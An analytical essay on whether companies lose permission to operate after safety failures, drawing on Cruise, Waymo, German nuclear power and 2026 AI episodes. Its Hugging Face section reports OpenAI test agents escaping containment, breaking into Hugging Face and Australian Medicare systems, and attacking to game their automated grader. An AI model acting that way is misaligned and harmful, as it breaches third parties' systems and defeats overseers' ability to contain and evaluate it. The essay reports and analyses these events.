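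An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that widespread distrust tends to produce demands for stricter regulation, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Confidence can also fall for reasons other than scientific evidence of harm. In the article's example, the share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. An AI developer could therefore lose trust without an accident, and a fall in trust after an accident might partly continue an earlier decline.

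Regulatory action cost Facebook more than any visible loss of users. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, was one of several agencies that made inquiries after the scandal. In early 2019 Facebook set aside $3 billion for a settlement with the commission, nearly halving its operating profit for that quarter (Meta, 2020). Ford's study of 25 announcements of fines under European data protection law suggests that investors notice such penalties. Share prices fell by about 1% on average over three days, a clearer effect than the breaches themselves had.

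## Companies and industries that lost permission after safety failures

Facebook lost a great deal of trust in 2018 but kept nearly all its users, which counts against the third premise, that lost trust leads people to withhold cooperation. Other companies have had to stop operating after a safety failure, but these cases support the premise only if someone with power over the company acted out of distrust. If a regulator would have closed the company anyway for breaking a rule, public distrust made no difference.

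Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, is the most useful case for thinking about AI developers. Its cars were AI systems that made decisions on public streets, among people who had never agreed to share the road with them. We also have an unusually detailed record of what the company knew after its worst accident and what it told the authorities.

### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise began offering driverless rides in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Before the accident, San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before they could expand, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission allowed unlimited expansion, and in October 2023 the city was still asking it to reverse the decision. City officials distrusted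 robotaxis but could not stop them, because two state agencies, the commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), controlled the permits.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her at about 19 miles an hour and ran over her before it stopped.

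The car's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. It was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, thought a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either. But an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have stopped to check. The first collision was therefore mostly the fault of the Nissan's driver, who fled, and the dragging was a competence failure by Cruise.

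### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise released the firm's report in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, before Cruise had briefed any government officials. But senior executives were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. One wrote that the company was "under siege". They showed journalists a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman, and kept showing it after they had the full video.

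Cruise planned to show officials the full 45-second video and wait for questions. In its online meetings with the DMV and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a poor internet connection probably disrupted the part that showed the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon, officials from the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the video without interruption. They noticed that the car had started moving again, had Cruise replay the video several times and asked about the movement.

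In the DMV's harsher account, the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had at least tried to play the whole video but could not be certain which version Cruise used. The DMV did not receive a copy until 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention GM's.

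In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The day after the crash, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and a written report that left out the dragging. Another report, ten days after the crash, left it out too. The admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' view that Cruise mishandled its disclosures without intending to deceive. Even if the first omission was a mistake, Cruise had time to correct it before the second report.

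### Who withdrew permission from Cruise

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two legal grounds. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash, and the company had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise could apply to get its permits back once it had corrected both problems.

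State regulations already listed both grounds, so the DMV did not need to show that the public had lost trust in Cruise.

Officials' own trust in Cruise probably mattered. The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Officials must judge whether a risk is unreasonable, and their judgement depends partly on what the company tells them. If Cruise had called the DMV the morning after the crash to say that its car had dragged a woman, and that it was keeping its cars off the road until engineers had corrected the software, the DMV might still have suspended the permits. But it would have had less reason to doubt that Cruise would do as it said.

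Cruise went further than the DMV required. On 27 October it told NHTSA that it would stop driverless operations in every city while it worked to rebuild public trust. California's order did not apply in Texas or Arizona, so the wider pause looks like a response to lost trust rather than to the law. However, NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October, and on 2 November Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems to change the software, so it might have wanted its cars off the road even if nobody had heard of the crash.

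The penalties came later and were small. The CPUC imposed the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information, or $112,500 in total, in a settlement reported by Claims Journal (2024). The criminal fine was $500,000. Cruise cost GM about $1.3 billion in 2024, so the two penalties together equalled about four hours of that spending.

The damage inside the company was much greater. Eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left, along with most of the senior executives, and in December 2023 Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel described the result as "a profound loss of public and governmental trust". The loss of governmental trust is well documented because officials put their reasons in writing, but the law firm did not measure public opinion.

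### Why General Motors stopped paying

Cruise spent 2024 trying to resume driverless service. It tested its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, and by October it had resumed limited driverless testing in Houston, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car (Fortune, 2024). Two months later GM announced it would stop funding robotaxis.

GM (2024) blamed the considerable time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It did not mention the crash. GM had an obvious reason to leave out an embarrassing accident, but its explanation is believable. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016 and that profits still seemed a long way off. Ford and Volkswagen had also made billion-dollar investments in driverless taxis before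 backing away.

Mathews still finds the crash hard to ignore, and she is right not to dismiss it. The suspension gave GM an extra year of large costs with very little income from Cruise, which fell further behind its main competitor, Waymo, which moved into new cities during that time. Robotaxis were expensive regardless of the suspension, but without the crash, GM might have given up in 2026 instead of 2024, or it might have kept going.

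The case therefore partly supports the third premise. Officials who had lost confidence in Cruise withdrew their cooperation, and they had legal grounds to do so. Cruise's owner, having lost patience, then stopped funding the company. Passengers and voters did not decide either outcome.

Uber's attempt at self-driving cars ended in a similar way. One of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold the business two years later. Mathews writes that Uber never regained trust after the death, but Uber was also trying to become profitable, which gave it good reason to sell an expensive research project anyway. Uber still carries passengers in cars with human drivers, and GM still sells cars. Each company lost permission for one product, or gave up trying to win it back, and had another business to rely on. A company that only builds AI models would have less to fall back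 on.

### Waymo under the same regulator

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also running robotaxis in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permits, and it kept operating. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in less than two years. Even if the Cruise crash convinced people in San Francisco that no driverless car was safe, the state did not act on that view.

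Waymo has since had its own safety failures, and the DMV has responded more narrowly. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely online. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they were "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

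The DMV restricted Waymo's permit but did not suspend it. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state that year over safety problems. It had resumed them in the summer, after identifying how its cars could better handle construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The DMV still let the cars carry passengers on ordinary streets, even though Waymo's earlier correction had not worked.

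There are several possible reasons why Cruise fared worse:

- A Cruise car had seriously injured someone, whereas Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zones.
- The DMV could remove most of the danger from Waymo's cars by keeping them off one type of road. A Cruise car might have dragged a pedestrian on any street.
- The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting what had happened. Its public explanation for restricting Waymo concerned only how the cars drove.

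The difference in honesty fits Eiser and White's findings on hidden errors, but we cannot separate honesty from the other two explanations by comparing two companies. We would learn much more from the DMV's response if a Waymo car dragged someone and the company reported it within the hour.

Like Cruise, Waymo did more than California required. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and on 19 November it filed two recalls with NHTSA. A regulator in one state can apparently change how a company operates across the country. Public trust may not be the reason, since a car that drives into a closed lane in California may do the same in Florida.

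Waymo could still lose more of its permission to operate. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars repeatedly passing stopped school buses. Most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix. Federal investigators are also examining an accident near a school in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a child, who had minor injuries.

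SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the California Teamsters, a trade union, have demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence. Many Teamsters drive for a living, so they have reasons unrelated to safety to oppose robotaxis. The union cannot revoke the licence itself and, like San Francisco's officials in 2023, must persuade a state agency to act.

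### German nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Officials can suspend one company's permit without asking the public, but governments usually need voters' support to close a whole industry. Public distrust may therefore matter more in industry-wide closures.

After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the German government decided to close every nuclear plant in Germany. An opinion article in IPS Journal attributes the decision to widespread public opposition. The article gives this explanation in a single sentence, but it is plausible. Under the law alone, a regulator could have closed a plant that failed an inspection, but closing all of them, including those that had passed, required a political decision.

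The disaster may have given the government a reason to act on existing distrust. Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades. Opposition grew only modestly after Chernobyl in Eiser's surveys, but a disaster abroad can lead a government to act without changing many minds if much of the public is already opposed and the government needs their votes.

The companies that ran Germany's nuclear plants lost their legal permission to operate them after the accident at Fukushima, a failure by a Japanese company that none of them controlled.

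Genetically modified crops lost acceptance in Europe without any comparable disaster. According to IPS Journal, the public had a lot of confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s, yet by the end of the decade European countries were considering bans. This suggests that an industry can lose permission when people merely suspect it is unsafe. It is weaker evidence that companies lose permission over safety failures, because it is hard to say what the failure was.

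Americans, like Europeans, came to distrust genetically modified crops, but American farmers kept growing them. A shopper who worries about genetically modified maize can try to avoid eating it, but she needs a willing legislature or regulator to stop farmers from planting it. Distrust alone was therefore not enough to keep the crops out of fields, and European governments' readiness to act on it seems to have mattered a great deal.

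IPS Journal also argues, based on these cases and the decline in Americans' support for vaccination, that people judge a technology partly by the institutions that oversee it. If that is right, an industry that weakens its regulator to avoid rules may lose the one body that could have reassured people after an accident. The German case complicates this argument, because Germany had a capable nuclear regulator and it did not save the industry.

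### Clearview AI's customers

A company can also survive condemnation from people who have no power over it. Many people called for a ban on Clearview AI's face-recognition software after learning how the company built its database. The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, concludes that society will agree to uses of AI only by companies that have already earned its trust.

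Clearview's history suggests that a company can operate without public trust. It found buyers among police forces, businesses, universities and private individuals before most people had heard of it. It did not need the public's trust because the public did not know what it was doing. The people whose photographs it collected were not its customers, so they had no subscriptions to cancel. A police force that found the software useful could keep buying it unless a court, a legislature or its city council intervened.

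The outcry did make it harder for Clearview to find new partners. For example, the controversy put people off its contact-tracing offer. A first-time buyer can decline a product without losing anything, but an organisation that already depends on it has to find a replacement. Public condemnation may therefore be better at stopping a company from expanding than at ending its existing business.

An AI developer with government customers could be in the same position. An intelligence agency that relies on the developer's models may care little that most voters dislike the company. It may even prefer a developer that needs the work because other customers have left.

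### What turns distrust into lost permission

The table sets out the six cases. Only two of them involved a whole industry.

| Case | Trigger | Who withdrew what | One company or an industry | How long | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Crash in October 2023 and incomplete disclosure | California suspended its permits; GM later ended its funding | One company | Its commercial robotaxis never returned | Waymo, taxis and private cars |
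| Uber's self-driving cars | Fatal crash in 2018 | Uber sold the business two years later | One company | Permanent for that business | Uber's own human drivers |
| Waymo | Cars in freeway construction zones in 2026 | California barred it from freeways; Waymo paused freeway rides elsewhere | One company | From 11 November 2026, with no end date | Slower routes and human drivers |
| German nuclear power | Fukushima disaster in 2011 | The government closed all the plants | The national industry | Permanent for those plants | Other sources of electricity |
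| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Growing distrust in the 1990s, with no single accident | Governments considered bans | The industry | No clear end | Conventional crops |
| Clearview AI | Newspaper report in January 2020 | Websites told it to stop taking images; people avoided its contact tracing | One company | Unclear | Other ways to trace contacts |

In each case where a company or industry had to stop, someone already had the power to stop it. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits immediately, and GM could stop funding it. San Francisco, the Teamsters and American shoppers lacked that power, and the businesses they objected to carried on. Because legislators act slowly, an AI developer whose model caused an accident would be in Cruise's position only if some official could suspend its work within weeks.

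The people with the power to withdraw permission also needed a reason they could defend. The DMV needed a ground in its regulations. Cruise gave it one when its car dragged a pedestrian and another when its staff did not mention the dragging. Concealment may break the law, and it also makes officials doubt whatever the company offers to keep its permit. An AI developer that hides a dangerous test result takes the same risk if it has a legal duty to report the result. If it has no such duty, officials may be furious but unable to act.

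Permission is easier to withdraw when there are substitutes. The DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road without stranding people in San Francisco, who could still take a Waymo or a taxi. Closing Germany's nuclear plants was a far bigger step, because the country had to get the electricity from somewhere else. Most chatbots have close substitutes, which makes a single AI developer easier to punish. But if a government used a model to defend hospitals from hackers and no other model could do the job, it would hesitate to switch that model off, even after an accident.

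How well a company could wait out a crisis depended on its finances. Facebook was making large profits in 2018 and could pay its penalties while it waited for the scandal to pass. Cruise was losing more than a billion dollars a year and depended on an owner that had other uses for its money. IPS Journal points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they bring in. They may be growing much faster than Cruise ever did, but a developer that needs new investment every year cannot afford a long suspension, whatever its users think of it.

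In these cases, public distrust had its clearest effects on whole industries, through governments that answer to voters. It took a regulator with detailed evidence, applying rules to one company's conduct, to single out Cruise for suspension. This is a difficulty for the argument about AI developers, which depends on public distrust causing the careless company to lose its permission to operate.

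### The trouble with famous cases

Six cases cannot show how often companies lose their permission to operate after a safety failure. People write about Cruise because it collapsed. A company that has a bad accident, apologises and carries on gets a week of news coverage but no case study. Anyone who learns about safety failures from famous scandals will therefore overestimate the danger they pose to companies.

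The studies of data breaches avoid some of this bias because they start with many announcements, including ones that almost nobody remembers. They mostly found small losses. A similar study of AI would list every serious accident at every developer, including those that developers reported themselves and the public ignored. It would then count how many led to a suspended permit, a cancelled contract or a lost investor.

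A study of lost social licence would also need to look at companies that stopped without an accident. Ford and Volkswagen gave up on robotaxis, and nobody describes them as having lost their social licence. If one of their cars had dragged a pedestrian a year earlier, many people would have said that was why they quit. When a company fails after a scandal, people can easily blame a loss of trust, but it is hard to prove that the company would otherwise have survived.

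Three of the six cases also come from one small industry, self-driving cars, in which companies need a state permit to put a car on the road and a single bad decision can visibly injure someone. The DMV knew within hours whose car had run over the woman in San Francisco, but an AI model might cause harm slowly or in another country, and investigators might never establish which developer's model was responsible.

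## What followed the AI safety failures of 2026

Three episodes in 2026 allow a more direct test of whether people withhold cooperation from an AI developer they distrust. In January, two governments blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. At the end of February, users deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, choosing each step as it goes.

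In all three episodes, people could eventually name the developer responsible, although OpenAI took a week to realise that it had caused the July attack.

### Grok and images of real people

People used Grok, the chatbot inside Elon Musk's social network X, to produce sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). They were the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*), though authorities elsewhere were also worried.

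X quickly backed down, announcing by 15 January that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them undressed, according to Abo Marq (2026), in *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. The Jakarta Post (2026) reports that the Malaysian regulator had received confirmation of new preventive measures but did not say what they were. Indonesia had lifted its block by 1 February, about three weeks after imposing it.

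The blocks were also easy to get round. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) found that people in both countries could still reach Grok by changing their internet settings or using a virtual private network, which hides the user's location.

Even a block that users could get around and that lasted only a few weeks may have helped to change the product. X restricted Grok within days of the first block, but other governments were pressing it to comply with their rules at the same time, so the change cannot be attributed to Indonesia and Malaysia alone.

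As with California's freeway ban on Waymo, officials acted against a particular danger and didn't have to show that Indonesians or Malaysians had stopped trusting xAI. It also helped that the harm was easy to understand. A minister can see what is wrong with a fake nude photograph of a real woman, but would need expert advice to judge whether a model is likely to escape from a test.

The fall in Americans' trust in xAI up to April 2026 may be partly due to the Grok episode, but Musk did many other things that year, and Morning Consult's published figures do not separate the effects.

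### The boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon was not an accident, and no model misbehaved. People objected to what the company had chosen to do.

Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. After the talks broke down, Sam Altman announced on 27 February that OpenAI had signed a deal, which he said contained the protections Anthropic had wanted. Many people did not believe him, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT spread on social media, some OpenAI employees criticised the company publicly, and its head of hardware resigned in protest.

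The best-known figure from the boycott is a 295% rise in uninstalls of ChatGPT, an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). It compares uninstalls of the US mobile app on Saturday 28 February with those on the day before. If 1,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, 3,950 would have deleted it on Saturday. The figure does not show that ChatGPT lost many of its users.

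Sensor Tower's average for the following days is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about three times the rate of the previous 30 days. Some of those who deleted it may have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser or reinstalled the app later.

The protest also discouraged new users. US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, and one-star reviews multiplied, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Anthropic benefited, with downloads of its chatbot, Claude, rising by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store that weekend, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge 295% after OpenAI defense deal*, which also reported the download figures.

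The boycott probably did OpenAI no lasting damage. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users after the backlash, though a marketing website is a weak source for the number. Later in March, the Atlantic Council thought the immediate controversy might be fading. Morning Consult's April polling also showed only a small fall in trust in OpenAI over the year. Landemore's figure of a billion monthly users in June is also unaudited, but it suggests that ChatGPT was still enormous three months after the backlash.

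Claude's gains may have lasted longer. ContentGrip reports that Claude's web traffic was up 43% from the month before and nearly 300% from the year before. Claude was therefore already growing fast, and some of its new users would have arrived without a boycott.

The protest did win a concession. Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and he promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. His own staff had criticized him as well as users, so it is hard to know which group persuaded him. Either way, criticism can make a company change its plans even if it loses few customers.

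Anthropic's refusal lost it the goodwill of a powerful customer. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a danger to national security, and Anthropic sued. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for the same decision. A developer that needs cooperation from both consumers and the government cannot always satisfy both, and it cannot assume that every group with power over it wants more caution.

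### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The third episode is closest to what people usually mean by an AI safety failure. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the test environment, which OpenAI had thought they could not do, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers.

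OpenAI asked the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already knew how to produce answers that would pass the test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

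The direct damage was modest compared with a crash or a poisoning. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agents downloaded four private collections of code from Hugging Face and also got into OpenAI's own systems. But the episode had high signal value, in Kasperson and colleagues' sense, because a developer had been wrong about whether it could contain its own models, and more capable models were on the way.

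The agents had also entered Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI said they did not obtain personal health records. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Eiser and White's findings on hidden errors make the dates important.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI found out | When OpenAI told others |
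|---|---|---|---|
| Took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site | From 13 May | It missed the activity at the time | Partly in August, and more fully after an outside researcher found it |
| Reached the internet from a closed test environment | By 26 May | At the time | August |
| Opened non-public Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | 10 September, by email to the Australian government |
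| Broke into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| Reached an outside chatbot during training | September | By 20 September | Late September |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot easily check when its staff first knew something.

### Delay and candour

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack only a day after finding the evidence. In its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the company called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and named one of the models involved. It later gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning. METR praised this as an excellent precedent.

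But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it and was investigating. OpenAI's first statement also left out earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team had noticed that models were reaching the internet from the test environment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI's staff told a security conference on 5 August that the trouble had begun in May, but the fullest account came only on 26 August. In that account, OpenAI conceded that the early signals could have led to a faster response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

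The omission may have an innocent explanation. On 21 July the company had known for one day that its agents were responsible, and the people writing the statement might not have connected the attack with an alert from May. The independent review cannot settle this, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July.

The Australian incident is a better test of candour, and reporting it counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could probably have kept quiet. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

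OpenAI learnt in August that its model had entered the Medicare portal but told no one in Australia until 10 September. It then emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a common reason for delay and sometimes a good one, but the hospitals in the medicine example would not have accepted it. The Australian public learnt of the breach in late September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed it. The government may have caused some of that further delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

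Outsiders also found incidents before OpenAI acknowledged them. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Researchers said the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described in August.

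Some of these gaps may be due to poor monitoring rather than dishonesty, since a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. Neither is reassuring, and someone who reads in October about an attack that happened in May cannot tell whether OpenAI hid it or missed it.

### The warnings from staff

At the end of September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the models escaped. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the article, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

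This resembles the medicine example, in which managers overruled a tester's warning. People who had blamed the July attack on an engineering mistake now had reason to think that managers had chosen speed over safety. If the account is right, the failure was partly one of integrity.

The employees were anonymous, and they may have left out facts that would make the executives look better, such as earlier false alarms. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all safety concerns seriously and needed to move faster on security.

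A second report, in November, described warnings that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people told the reporters that staff had complained to executives and the board about weak security. The complaints were mostly about spies and thieves getting hold of OpenAI's technology, not about models escaping, but they are still relevant because they suggest that management had a habit of putting speed first. However, the sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances.

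### Users, customers and investors

Large numbers of ChatGPT users deleted the app over a contract in February. Their response to the intrusion in July is much less clear. Landemore's figure of a billion monthly users dates from June, so it cannot show whether anyone left after the intrusion.

There are reasons to expect users to react less strongly to the intrusion than to the contract. The contract involved a moral choice, and people who objected could switch to a competitor that had made the opposite one. The intrusion happened in an internal test and did not affect anyone's chatbot. Reports of similar incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic followed, so users who wanted to leave OpenAI over safety had no obviously safer alternative.

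Hugging Face had more reason than anyone to break with OpenAI, but it did not. In Hugging Face's first statement, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to some of its models for defending computer systems. Delangue also used the occasion to argue that no company working in secret could make AI safe. This was a form of criticism, but he did not withhold anything OpenAI needed.

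Other business customers are harder to observe, because companies rarely announce that they have decided not to renew a contract. OpenAI evidently thought that customers still cared most about performance and price. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it promoted the model's better slides and spreadsheets and claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's best model at professional work for a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

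Investors do not seem to have been deterred. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though the round had not closed, so the funding was not yet certain. OpenAI had also postponed listing its shares until the following year, while Anthropic was days away from listing its own. Bloomberg does not give a reason for the postponement, so we can't assume it resulted from the intrusion.

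Unlike Facebook in 2018, OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish audited quarterly results. Until it lists its shares, reports of its income will depend on what it chooses to announce and what unnamed sources tell journalists. Outsiders might not notice a moderate loss of business customers.

### Resignations, a letter and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the second week of September attracted more attention than any other in 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and his post received more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post making a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

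Several of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly but did not leave as he had. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support efforts to deliberately pace AI development. The signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed concern but did not withhold their labour.

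Coxon's huge audience does not make his warning more likely to be true. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon was lucky in his timing, because many Americans were already angry about data centres by September. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

The main difficulty for the third premise is that Coxon resigned from Anthropic, not from the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. His resignation was a judgement on the whole AI race.

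By 9 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests above safety.

OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear rules on sensitive information and were not punished for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. A company is entitled to protect its secrets,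 and disappearing messages would make most employers suspicious. But whatever OpenAI intended, three dismissals so soon after reports of ignored warnings will make other employees hesitate to raise an alarm.

In 2026, staff mostly used their power over developers to attract attention.

### Legislators

Within about two days of Coxon's post, US Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Their agreement was unusual, but neither could restrict OpenAI alone. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by March, months before the intrusion, so not every new proposal in the autumn was a response to it.

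Australia's parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before anyone in the government knew about the Medicare breach. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had to "rebuild trust with the Australian people". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

Six days later the committee sent its early advice to Albanese. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see the models early. Developers would have to report incidents promptly and meet clear deadlines.

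The committee wanted somebody inside OpenAI to check its safety because members did not trust the company's own account. They did not propose banning ChatGPT or stopping OpenAI from doing business. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that they also supported investment in data centres. The government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia.

These recommendations had not become law by the end of November. The government planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. The government's power over OpenAI may also be limited, since a company that dislikes Australia's conditions for training models can train them elsewhere. Rules on selling models to Australians would be harder to avoid.

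The Australian case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a failure changed public opinion. Australians were already wary of AI when they heard about the Medicare breach. In a JWS Research survey carried out a month earlier, in August, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

### Pauses and a cancelled launch

The largest restrictions on OpenAI in 2026 were self-imposed. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays" to its research.

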